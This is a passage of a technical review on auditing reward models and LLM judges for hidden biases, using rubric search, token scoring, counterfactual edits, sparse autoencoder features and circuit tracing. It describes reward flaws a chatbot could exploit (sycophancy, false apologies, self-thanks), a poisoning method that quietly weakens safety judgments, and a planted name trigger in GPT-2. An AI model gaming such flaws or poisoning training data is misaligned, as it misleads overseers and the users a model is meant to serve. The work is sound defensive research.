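OpenAI's Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO) produces a whole grading rubric instead of a list of separate attributes. Sodhi and colleagues search for the rubric that makes an LLM judge agree as closely as possible with a given reward model. Let p be the reward model's probability that the first of two answers is better, and q the probability from the judge with the rubric. ARGO minimises the average over many pairs of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is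 from another:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If p is 0.67 and the judge arrives at 0.60, the divergence is about 0.01. If the judge arrives at 0.20, which reverses the preference, the divergence is about 0.52.

A language model writes candidate rubrics, and a fixed LLM judge uses each one to grade pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write rubrics whose grades best agree with the reward model. The instructions for each new round also include the results of earlier attempts.

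Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models for chat, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (Population A) and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies (Population B). The rubric for Population A rewarded concrete results such as code and lists "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It described a reward model that favours accepting the user's premise and confirming it in a confident tone, and that may penalise caution. Sodhi and colleagues call this mild sycophancy and compare it with the GPT-4o episode. The rubric for Population B described a reward model that favours direct answers and short refusals, and penalises invented specifics and claims to have done things the model can't do, such as sending an email. The two groups saw different prompts and answers, so the contrast doesn't come from their preferences alone.

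ARGO also exposed a gap in a reward model for web page design. Its rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one comparison, the reward model preferred the better-looking page even though its buttons were broken.

For Population A, rubrics trained to match the reward model reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices and is therefore easier to describe. Elsewhere in their work, accuracy means agreement with the reward model. If it does here too, the rubrics trained to match that model had a built-in advantage.

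Even at 76% agreement, the rubric gets about one verdict in four wrong, and an unlisted bias could be affecting those verdicts. The 76% also describes the rubric as a whole, so a single line about confident tone could be wrong or have no effect, yet remain in the rubric because the other lines account for the agreement. An auditor should treat each line as a hypothesis and test it with counterfactual pairs.

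Sodhi and colleagues also note that ARGO learns one rubric per domain, which may be too coarse where standards vary, as they do between sales reports and legal documents. They don't know how reliably deleting an unwanted line from a rubric and training a model with the edited version would improve behaviour without causing new problems.

### Scoring every one-word answer

When answers are very short, an auditor can score every possible answer instead of searching. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

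The rankings differed greatly. One model ranked "love", "wonder" and the obscure coinage "sonder" near the top, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The second model gave its lowest scores mostly to code fragments, but "homosexuals" also ranked almost last.

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The data contained about 1.8 million votes on more than 7,000 topics. "Black people" ranked around 200th with the visitors and, on average, around 6,600th with the reward models. The visitors weren't a representative sample and they saw pictures that the models didn't, but those differences seem too small to account for a gap of this size. Christian and colleagues suspect that terms for minorities appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers of the training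 data, which would teach a model to mark down the word itself. A further search among answers of two or three tokens supports this. "Jews" turned up in the lowest-scoring replies both to the question about the greatest thing and to one about the worst, so the low score doesn't follow from the meaning of the question. (That search used the model's gradients and so needed access to its weights.)

The models agreed only moderately with one another. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, the average correlation was 0.55 between pairs of models and 0.29 between a model and the website's visitors. An auditor who finds no bias in one reward model can't assume the same of another, even if both do well on the same benchmark.

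Scoring every token is the only one of these methods that can show that something is completely absent, but it covers just one-word replies to one prompt. Reward models rarely grade such replies, and it's unclear how much of the pattern in their scores applies to ordinary paragraphs.

### Generating answers that the reward model misjudges

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model's own scores to generate answers that are clearly good but score badly, or clearly bad but score well. To find good answers that score badly, they start with a language model trained to write good answers. At each step they take its five most likely next tokens and choose mainly the one that gives the partial answer the lowest reward, with some weight on fluency. Every token is therefore one that a well-behaved model might have written. To find bad answers that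 score well, they train a model on reversed preferences so that it writes bad answers, and choose the tokens that raise the reward.

The method, called REFORM, found good answers with wrongly low scores more often than random changes or prompting an LLM with a fixed list of attributes did. It had no such advantage in finding bad answers with wrongly high scores, and missed some that the simpler methods found. It found more of these bad answers when its choice was widened to ten or more tokens, but the text became less readable.

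In one example, a user asks how to cause a panic by hacking a bank. The reward model gave −1.2 to a refusal full of stray capitals and misspellings, and 2.1 to an answer with advice on manipulating the market. This ranking is wrong, but the spelling may not be the reason. The preferred answer to this prompt in the training data also describes how to carry out the attack, so the reward model may have learned to score refusals low. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds "examples of failures not the reasons for the failures".

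The examples can still be useful without a diagnosis. Pathmanathan and Huang added corrected versions to the training data, which increased the number of pairs by about 10%, and retrained the reward model from scratch. The retrained model was 35% to 45% more robust on average to changes such as padding and misspelling, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs was less than two percentage points lower.

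### A good prediction can give the wrong reason

Most of these methods produce a description such as "the reward model prefers structured answers". The description may predict the verdicts well but still be wrong about what causes them, as a comparison of average scores can be.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, measured how often this happens. They gave GPT-4o pairs of answers that a reward model had scored and asked it to explain the preference. They then tested whether each explanation predicted which answer the reward model had preferred, and whether editing the answers changed their scores as the explanation implied. Adding the named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. Across three reward models, GPT-4o's explanations predicted the preference 75% to 79% of the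 time, but only 35% to 38% passed both editing tests. About 25% would have passed if the edits had moved the scores up or down at random. Explanations from a fixed list of attributes passed both tests only 19% to 23% of the time.

He and colleagues then trained smaller models to write explanations that pass both tests. The best of these predicted 92% of one reward model's preferences, but only 48% of its explanations also held up when someone acted on them. Clumsy edits may have caused some of the failures, although two LLMs rated a sample of the edits above 9 out of 10 on average.

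Passing both tests doesn't prove an explanation correct either. One explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving any context. The question was why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer was a muddled paragraph that seemed to say they have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the front raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but the edit made the answer clearly correct as well as more direct. The edit to the other answer is a cleaner test of directness because it only moved the correct statement from the front to the end, and it lowered the score by only 1.3.

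### When the reference judge has the same bias

A search that relies on a reference judge can't find a bias that the judge shares with the reward model. The LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, for example, favoured sycophantic answers much more than people did. If the reference judge in an evolutionary search had that bias, J(A) for sycophancy would be above 0.5, and the program would discard the candidate however much the reward model rewarded it. Wang and colleagues inspected the final list by hand, but this could only remove candidates, not restore those the program had discarded in earlier rounds.

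ARGO can miss biases in a similar way. If the LLM judge already favours confident answers as much as the reward model does, the rubric can match the reward model's verdicts without mentioning confidence. REFORM depends on LLMs too, since Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to confirm that a good answer was still good after the changes.

A reference judge can also penalize something harmless. One of the 17 candidate biases for Skywork-V2-8B was suggesting that users distressed by a conspiracy theory talk to a mental health professional. Some readers would find that condescending and others kind, so whether it counts as a bias depends on the audit's requirements.

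Using questions with known answers avoids the problem. Where no such questions exist, having humans vote on a random sample of the discarded candidates would reduce it. Internal tools may also avoid it, since they can reveal a feature that raises the reward whether or not a second judge approves of that feature. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for undesirable features that increased the score. Their first attempts were less successful than the search from outside the model, but they think the approach deserves further study.

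## Reading the features behind a reward score

Searches from outside a reward model can test only cues that a person or a language model has thought of, and many of these searches need a second judge to decide which cues are unwanted. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features give auditors another source of candidate cues. An auditor can divide the reward model's score among these features and look for any that shouldn't affect it.

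### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector a, usually a few thousand numbers, into a much longer list of strengths f, one for each feature. The decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the vector:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. Each column of the matrix W₂ is one feature's direction. The rebuilt vector â is therefore the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus the constant b₂.

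Training runs millions of recorded activations through both parts and adjusts the matrices and constants to reduce the loss given earlier, ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁. If λ is 0.1, using a feature at a strength of 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. As a result, most features stay off for any given text. Many newer SAEs drop the λ‖f‖₁ penalty and use a rule called TopK, which keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. This lets the designer directly choose how many features can be active, for example 64 out of 16,384.

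Both methods learn features that help reconstruct activations, without taking the reward into account, so many features in a reward model's dictionary may have little effect on the model's score.

Auditors can sometimes use a published SAE instead of training one. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, on reward models built from it. The SAEs reconstructed activations well in layers 0 to 9 of 32 but much less accurately in later layers, probably because reward training changes those layers more. Even in the early layers, running a reward model on the reconstructed activations changed its score by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) measured the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a later version of one of these models and found averages of 4.5 to 9.4 points across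 four types of comparison. An SAE trained on the general model may therefore be adequate for studying clear preferences but not close ones.

### How features get their labels

An SAE's features are identified only by number. A person or an LLM has to label each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest, so the labels depend on how well they interpret those texts. Researchers often ask the LLM to rate the texts too, for example on how consistent they are, from 1 to 5.

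LLMs seem to read features about as well as people do. In *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and human annotators rated how closely 500 features were related to safety. More than 80% of the ratings were identical, and none differed by more than two points. But both saw the same sample texts, so they could agree and still be wrong about what had activated a feature.

For example, GPT-4o-mini had labelled one of the borrowed features that Sun and colleagues examined "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". The texts that activated it most strongly included a property advertisement and an announcement about a marketing team, and they shared the double asterisk that marks bold type. An auditor who searched the labels for formatting cues would have missed this feature.

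A sparse decomposition doesn't by itself show which dimension stands for which attribute. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the labels in advance. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) name attributes such as length and confidence before training, then train one dimension of an SAE-like network to follow each. However, the named dimensions cover only cues that someone has already identified.

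### Dividing a score among the features

The score r of a standard reward model is a weighted sum of its final activations, plus a constant. If w is the list of weights and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction gives

r ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ) + constant

Nadaf includes this formula in reward-lens, a software library for examining reward models. The product w·dᵢ is the feature's weight, the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the score. An auditor can calculate this weight for every feature in the dictionary without running the reward model on any text. The strength fᵢ varies from answer to answer.

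Suppose a reward model has only two features that matter. One has the label "correct reasoning" and a weight of 0.8, and the other has the label "bulleted lists" and a weight of 0.5. The model compares two answers:

| | Correct reasoning | Bulleted lists | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.60 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 1.70 |
| Answer B | 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 2.2 × 0.5 = 1.10 | 2.06 |

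Answer B outscores answer A by 0.36 because it gains 1.00 on lists and loses 0.64 on reasoning. If the auditor sets the list feature to zero in both answers, B loses, 0.96 to 1.60. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance that a person prefers B falls from 59% to 35%. If lists shouldn't count for this task, a spurious cue decided the original comparison.

A real reward score can't be fully divided among SAE features, because the SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly and the part it misses also contributes to the score. That part has no label, so a bias there could go unnoticed.

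The division also holds only for an SAE at the end of the model, and most SAEs read a middle layer. Later layers can amplify a feature, cancel it or combine it with others, so its direct contribution may differ from the effect of removing it. Nadaf compared the two for the attention and MLP blocks of two reward models, using about 695 pairs of answers for each model. The rank correlation averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, so a block's direct contribution was almost useless for predicting the effect of removing it. Nadaf didn't test SAE features, but they pass through the same layers. An auditor should therefore treat a list of contributions as a shortlist, then remove each feature and run the model again.

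### Cues in an early preference model

Riggs (2024) applied roughly this procedure to a preference model (another name for a reward model) in the forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. The model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on Anthropic's public data about helpful and harmless answers. Jannik Brinkmann trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each for six of its layers.

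Removing every feature in turn would have taken too many runs, so Riggs began with a cheaper estimate called attribution patching. It uses the gradient ∂r/∂f, the rate at which the reward changes when a feature's strength changes slightly:

change in r from removing the feature ≈ −f × ∂r/∂f

One calculation gives estimates for all the features at once. The formula assumes that the reward changes at a constant rate as a feature's strength falls to zero, which may not be true, so Riggs improved the estimate by using gradients from four steps along the way. Riggs then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time and measured the actual effect. This took about 100 times less computation than removing all 32,000.

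Riggs read the texts that activated the most influential features, then wrote short answers to simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", to test whether the cues these features seemed to respond to changed the reward.

| Cue in the answer | Effect on the reward | Result of removing the related features |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lower | One preferred answer rose from 4.79 to 6.02 |
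| Repeated text | Lower | Most of the loss disappeared in one test, but not in a larger set |
| Web addresses | Lower | The loss remained even without the top five features |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Higher | The gain usually shrank but didn't disappear |
| Telling the user "you're right" and admitting a mistake | Higher | The gain shrank but didn't disappear |

The last two cues are the most troubling because they increased the reward for an answer that was already correct. A chatbot trained with this model could get a higher reward by thanking itself or by apologising for a mistake it hadn't made. The apology also increased the reward on three other questions, including who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*.

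Riggs edited both the text and the activations, and the results support each other. Adding the phrase changed the reward, and removing the features reversed part of that change. Because the reversal was only partial, the features Riggs had found were only some of those involved. Riggs also searched only the 2,000 pairs, out of about 155,000, on which the model's scores differed most. He found no cue that worked for the features that seemed to respond to film titles and famous people, and the SAEs for later layers were poor.

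In the comments, one reader asked whether the method was any better than looking at high-scoring answers, guessing what they had in common and testing the guess. Riggs hadn't made that comparison. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, counted phrases in the preference data. "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. An auditor with access to the training data could have found the "https://" imbalance in minutes without an SAE.

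Riggs replied that features can also show what else an edit has changed. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias might also remove a full stop, and the reward model might be responding to that. This would be an advantage because LLMs often change more than the intended attribute when they rewrite an answer. This use is untested here, and it would work only for side effects that the SAE represents.

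### Building the features into the reward model

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) design a reward model, SARM, around the SAE to avoid the problems of dividing a score. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model using about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the last token of each sentence as input so that the features would describe whole sentences. They then discarded every layer above the SAE, kept its encoder fixed and attached a new linear head. The score is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by its weight, so it contains no reconstruction error and no later layers can change it.

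Zhang and colleagues trained SARM on about 80,000 preference pairs. The version they built from the lower half of an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a well-known reward model about twice its size and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. When they replaced the pretrained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. So the more readable design didn't reduce accuracy, and the pretrained features seem to have helped.

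The researchers also adjusted the model by hand. They found the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for everything else. A developer could presumably also lower the weight of an unwanted cue.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the features. Those with positive weights included "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations", while those with negative weights included "derogatory and offensive" and "harmful actions and advice". The researchers present this as evidence that SARM rewards the right things, and they report no unwanted cues.

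The sample texts cast doubt on some of the feature labels. One of the three samples for "ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The "guidance and support" feature also has a positive weight, and two of its three samples are friendly sign-offs. SARM reads only the last token of an answer, which is where a feature for polite closings would be active, so both features could be rewarding a stock final sentence. Two of the three samples for "calculations and programming" end with a boxed final answer. Three samples are too few to establish what a feature responds to, but an easy test would be to add the same closing line to a few hundred answers and see whether their scores rise.

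SARM also can't be used to audit an existing reward model, because it replaces that model with a new one that may have different biases.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) also built a reward model from SAE features, but left the underlying language model unchanged. They picked the 128 features that were active more often in preferred answers and the 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. For each answer, they measured how far the language model's activations pointed along each feature's direction, and trained a small network to turn the 256 measurements into a score. With Gemma 2 9B as the language model, this network scored the preferred answer higher 94.4% of the time on a set of safety questions, 90.2% on adversarial prompts and 93.6% on questions about common misconceptions.

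Accuracy was still 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7% when random directions replaced the chosen ones. Carefully selecting features added only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points, so a reward model's accuracy is weak evidence that its features mean what their labels suggest. Liu and colleagues were trying to make reward models more efficient and didn't search the features for spurious cues.

### Using safety features to change the training data

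In SAFER, Shi and colleagues used features to find out which training examples shape a reward model's attitude to safety. They trained two reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each model's activations. To find the features that distinguish safe from unsafe answers, they calculated

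s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where h⁺ is a feature's total strength over all the preferred answers, h⁻ is its total over the rejected ones, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across features. The constant keeps rare features from getting extreme values. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 gets 0.40, but one with totals of 3 and 1 gets only 0.02.

GPT-4o rated how relevant the features with the most extreme values were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that received the top rating. They then gave each preference pair a safety score based on how much more active the safe features were, and how much less active the unsafe features were, in the preferred answer than in the rejected one.

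To test these scores, the researchers damaged the training data on purpose. They reversed the preference in the pairs with the highest safety scores, trained a new reward model on the result and measured its accuracy on the safety and chat sections of RewardBench. These are the results for the smaller model after they reversed 5% of the pairs:

| How they chose the pairs to reverse | Safety | Chat |
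|---|---|---|
| No pairs reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the gap between the two rewards | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| By SAFER's safety scores | 71.8 | 91.3 |

SAFER lowered the safety score the most and did not lower the chat score. Reversing 0.5% of the pairs, or roughly 500, reduced the safety score to 83.1. This suggests that the features are much better than GPT-4o-mini's ratings at identifying which pairs teach a reward model about safety. Someone who could alter a small part of a preference dataset might therefore weaken a reward model's safety judgments without lowering its score on a test of ordinary chat.

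Cleaning the data produced smaller effects. When Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores, the smaller model's safety result rose from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0 for the smaller model and 94.3 for the larger. Both models improved with the targeted removal, but the gains were not much larger than the variation among the random removals, which ranged from 91.2 to 93.0 for the smaller model.

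They also directly tested one feature, which was active in refusals and in text that discouraged violence or hate speech. Multiplying its strength by five raised the scores of preferred answers by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs, but by only 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. This is causal evidence, which most work on feature labels lacks, but it covers only one feature and 40 pairs.

SAFER has a serious drawback for an auditor. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings to remove features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers for reasons unrelated to safety, and these would include spurious cues. An audit could use the same procedure but keep the features that SAFER discards.

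SAFER counts one of the 32 features as unsafe because it was more active in rejected answers, and its label is "harmful or unsafe content". Yet the human annotator described it as a feature for avoiding violence and emphasising respect. In one example, the rejected answer refuses to give tips on a combat move in the video game *Dark Souls*. The feature may be detecting excessive caution, which is a different fault from harmfulness and needs a different correction.

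Of these studies, only Riggs's found unwanted cues without starting from a list. Among those cues, sycophancy was already a familiar problem and the penalty for web addresses was visible in the data, so the odd reward for "Thank you. No problem!" is the best candidate for something new. Sun and colleagues also found features for a spurious cue, but they had set out to find features for formatting.

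### When a reasoning feature tracks finished answers

In the invented example, the auditor trusted the "correct reasoning" feature and suspected the "bulleted lists" one. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, give a reason to suspect both. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning. They then trained an SAE on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, as it read these solutions, and looked for features that separated good reasoning from bad.

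The researchers used a silhouette score to measure how well the groups separated. The score is close to 1 when each group forms its own tight cluster and close to 0 when the groups overlap. With all 16,384 features, it was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that best distinguished the groups and plotted the solutions on a two-dimensional map. Reporting only the higher score would make it seem that they had found the features of good reasoning.

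Nagilla and colleagues then tried to separate the two groups without using activations. They measured success with AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random good solution above a random bad one, where 0.5 is chance. AUC can't be compared directly with the silhouette score because the scales differ. A simple classifier based on which words and phrases appeared in the text reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. Another classifier reached 0.70 using only three facts about each solution: its length, whether its reasoning section had a proper end, and whether it contained a boxed final answer. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones.

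The researchers conclude that their features mostly track whether a solution is complete. They have strong evidence that the features track something simpler than reasoning, but weaker evidence that it is completeness. The AUC of 0.70 has a margin of ±0.20, and removing the words associated with final answers barely affected the text classifier. The two groups may also differ in subject matter or vocabulary.

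The silhouette score of 0.79 came from fitting the SAE to the same 2,000 solutions later used to measure the separation, and from choosing features for their ability to separate those solutions. When Nagilla and colleagues repeated the analysis with a published SAE that had not been trained on these solutions, the score was only 0.02, even after they selected its 50 most different features.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that word-level cues can make features appear to track reasoning. It does not rule out that some features respond to both the words and the reasoning, or that reasoning is spread over many features that mean little on their own.

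An auditor could apply the same controls before relying on a label such as "correct reasoning", by checking whether length, a boxed answer or a list of common phrases predicts the feature's strength as well as the label does. SARM is an obvious model to check, because its samples for "calculations and programming" include boxed answers.

### Features that miss their own subject

Labels describe the texts that activate a feature, but not the similar texts that fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often similar texts activate a feature. For each feature, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activated it and asked for ten new ones of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that also activate it.

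They applied this test to 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million. Of the 1,347 features whose meaning seemed clearest, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts didn't explain these failures. Human annotators judged 62 texts that had not activated the feature and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for texts that had activated it.

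So only about 6% of the clear features were unreliable, but the true rate may be higher. Tian and colleagues had already excluded about four in five features for being rare or for becoming inactive when the text was cut short. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew.

One cause is feature absorption. If an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it can activate fewer features by using only the algebra feature on an algebra problem. The mathematics feature then fails to activate on some mathematics, despite its label. In the invented example, a "bulleted lists" feature might not activate on lists of ingredients because a cookery feature has absorbed them. An auditor who removed the "bulleted lists" feature would conclude that the reward model had stopped favouring lists, when it still favoured them in recipes.

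Several features can also share one concept, which is called feature splitting. Riggs found separate features for the different parts of a web address, and a second feature for repeated text that was active on the punctuation afterwards. Splitting probably explains some of the reward differences that remained when Riggs removed the most obvious features. To remove a cue, an auditor has to find every feature that represents it, and can only tell whether any are left by testing on new text.

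### Different dictionaries for the same model

A better SAE may not solve these problems, because the model may not have a single true set of features to find. Joshi and colleagues' warning that quite different dictionaries can do about equally well suggests this, as do two studies from 2025. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting values, and found that the runs shared about 30% of the features in a large dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues showed that an SAE can split another SAE's features into smaller ones. For example, a feature for Einstein split into scientist, Germany and famous person.

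This is acceptable if the auditor is looking for spurious cues, since any dictionary that exposes a real bias is useful. It's a bigger problem for a claim such as "lists account for 1.10 points of this score", because another dictionary could divide the same score differently. It also weakens negative findings, since an auditor who finds no feature for flattery in one SAE might find one in another.

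SAEs trained separately on different layers often contain near-copies of the same feature. Barez and colleagues describe a newer design, the crosscoder, which reads several layers at once, represents them all with one shared list of feature strengths, and rebuilds each layer with a separate decoder. This removes the duplicates and shows whether a feature stays the same through the model or changes in later layers. Researchers have also used crosscoders to find features that two models share. Comparing a language model with the reward model built from it in this way might reveal what reward training added.

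### Whether features beat simpler tools

The most influential criticism of SAEs came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in them. In March 2025, the team published negative results on using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, a classifier built on SAE features did worse than an ordinary probe on the raw activations, which also needed less compute. The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it kept them as one tool among others.

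SparseRM is a small counterexample. Liu and colleagues also trained a version on the raw activations, and on held-out pairs it matched the SAE version or beat it by up to 0.3 points. But when they used each version to filter new training data for the language model, the models trained on the SAE version's data did better on all three tests, by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They think the selected directions are less affected by the difference between the original pairs and the newly generated ones. The gains are small enough that chance could explain them, and random directions might have done nearly as well here too.

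Peng, Movva and colleagues offered a more general reply in their 2025 paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They argue that the negative results mostly concern concepts researchers could already name. A probe is hard to outperform when you know what you are looking for and have labelled examples, but SAEs are more promising when nobody knows what to look for. Supporters can also cite an exercise in which auditors used SAEs to help uncover an objective researchers had hidden in a language model.

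The distinction fits the evidence on judges fairly well. Counterfactual pairs are simpler and more reliable than features for measuring a known cue such as length. SAEs could plausibly help find unknown cues, but this is largely unproven because most studies of reward models had other aims. The fairest test would be to run an SAE search and an outside search on the same reward model with the same budget, then count the biases each finds that hold up on new prompts. The closest to this so far is the early attempt by Wang and colleagues, in which the outside search did better.

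## Finding where inside the judge the verdict is decided

An SAE feature can show that a judge's activations contain information about a cue, but not which parts of the judge use that information to reach a verdict. Researchers look for those parts by changing or removing components and seeing whether the verdict changes. If a bias depends on a handful of attention heads, a developer may be able to switch them off. If it depends on most of the network, the developer probably has to retrain or replace the judge.

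### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights alone don't establish which part of the text decided a verdict. At each position, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the text so far and copies more information from tokens with higher weights. A head could put 0.8 of its weight on the second answer's bullet points just as an LLM judge names the winner, even if the bullet points didn't decide the verdict.

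Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, gave reasons to doubt that attention weights explain a model's predictions. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text word by word, with one attention layer on top. One network gave a film review a 0.01 chance of being positive and attended mostly to the word "waste". Without changing the rest of the network, Jain and Wallace found another set of attention weights that emphasised "was" instead and still produced 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random moved the prediction by a median of only 0.006. They also compared attention with more direct measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changes the prediction, and found an average rank correlation below 0.5 on every dataset.

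Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights by hand, separately for each text, which doesn't show that a trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the originals with attention as different as possible. The resulting weights were less extreme than the handmade ones, and less useful than the original weights to a simpler model that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, that model scored 0.905 on a standard accuracy measure (F1) with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives, which is worse than it scored when weighting every word equally. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide an explanation, though not the only one. *Revisiting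 Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried the same training method on question answering and inference tasks, where it failed to produce different attention.

Neither side studied a model like a modern judge, which has hundreds of attention heads or more across dozens of layers. By the middle layers, the vector at each position contains information from much of the earlier text. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) points out that a model may store its assessment of a whole sentence at the closing full stop. A head that collects the assessment from there would appear to rely on punctuation. Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not what the information is or whether the verdict depends on it.

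### Attribution, patching and ablation

Eshuijs and colleagues also show how to trace a bias whose source is known. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to label film reviews as negative (A) or positive (B). In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted a "bad" actor's name into negative reviews or a "good" actor's name into positive ones. The classifier learned to associate each name with its label. Inserting the bad actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and inserting the good actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%.

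The cheapest way to look for the components responsible is direct logit attribution. It relies on the fact that every component adds to the final vector, which the model multiplies by fixed weights to score each label. If c is the vector a component adds, and u(A) and u(B) are the weights for the two labels, the component's direct contribution to the gap between the labels' scores is

c · (u(A) − u(B))

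One run of the model gives this number for every component. As with SAE features, this direct contribution leaves out any effect that passes through later components. Suppose an early head adds a signal that is orthogonal to the final weights, but an MLP block ten layers later converts it into a large contribution towards A. The head's attribution is zero, although removing the head would change the verdict.

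Patching captures these indirect effects. It takes three runs:

1. The model labels a review that contains the "bad" actor, and the researchers record the gap between the scores.
2. The model labels the same review with a neutral name of the same length in tokens, and they save its activations.
3. The model labels the first review again, but with one component's activation replaced by the saved one.

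If the third run's gap moves towards the second run's, that component carries some of the name's effect. Path patching refines this method by passing the replacement only to chosen later components, which separates a component's direct effect from its effect through others. To test a judge this way, an auditor would use two runs that differ in a suspected cue, such as the order of the answers.

Ablation needs no second text. Researchers set a component's output to zero or, to remove one direction u of length 1 from an activation a, compute

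a′ = a − (a · u)u

Zeroing a large component can damage a model whatever the component's function, so a fair test also ablates random components of the same size.

In the film classifier, patching identified one head in layer 11 and, to a lesser degree, two in layer 10. The layer 11 head attended more to the planted names than to random ones and pushed the prediction towards the label associated with the planted name. A second round of patching traced its information back to the MLP blocks, mainly the first. Researchers call such a set of connected components a circuit. Copying only this circuit's activations into reviews with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the "bad" actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% of the effect on negative ones.

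Switching off the heads reduced the average accuracy lost to misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6, and accuracy on unaltered reviews changed by less than one point. Almost all of the remaining loss came from negative reviews with the "good" actor, where accuracy was 62%, compared with 73% for the original names. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for ablated ones. An ablation that has no effect therefore doesn't prove that the component had no role.

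### Position and length bias in 41 judges

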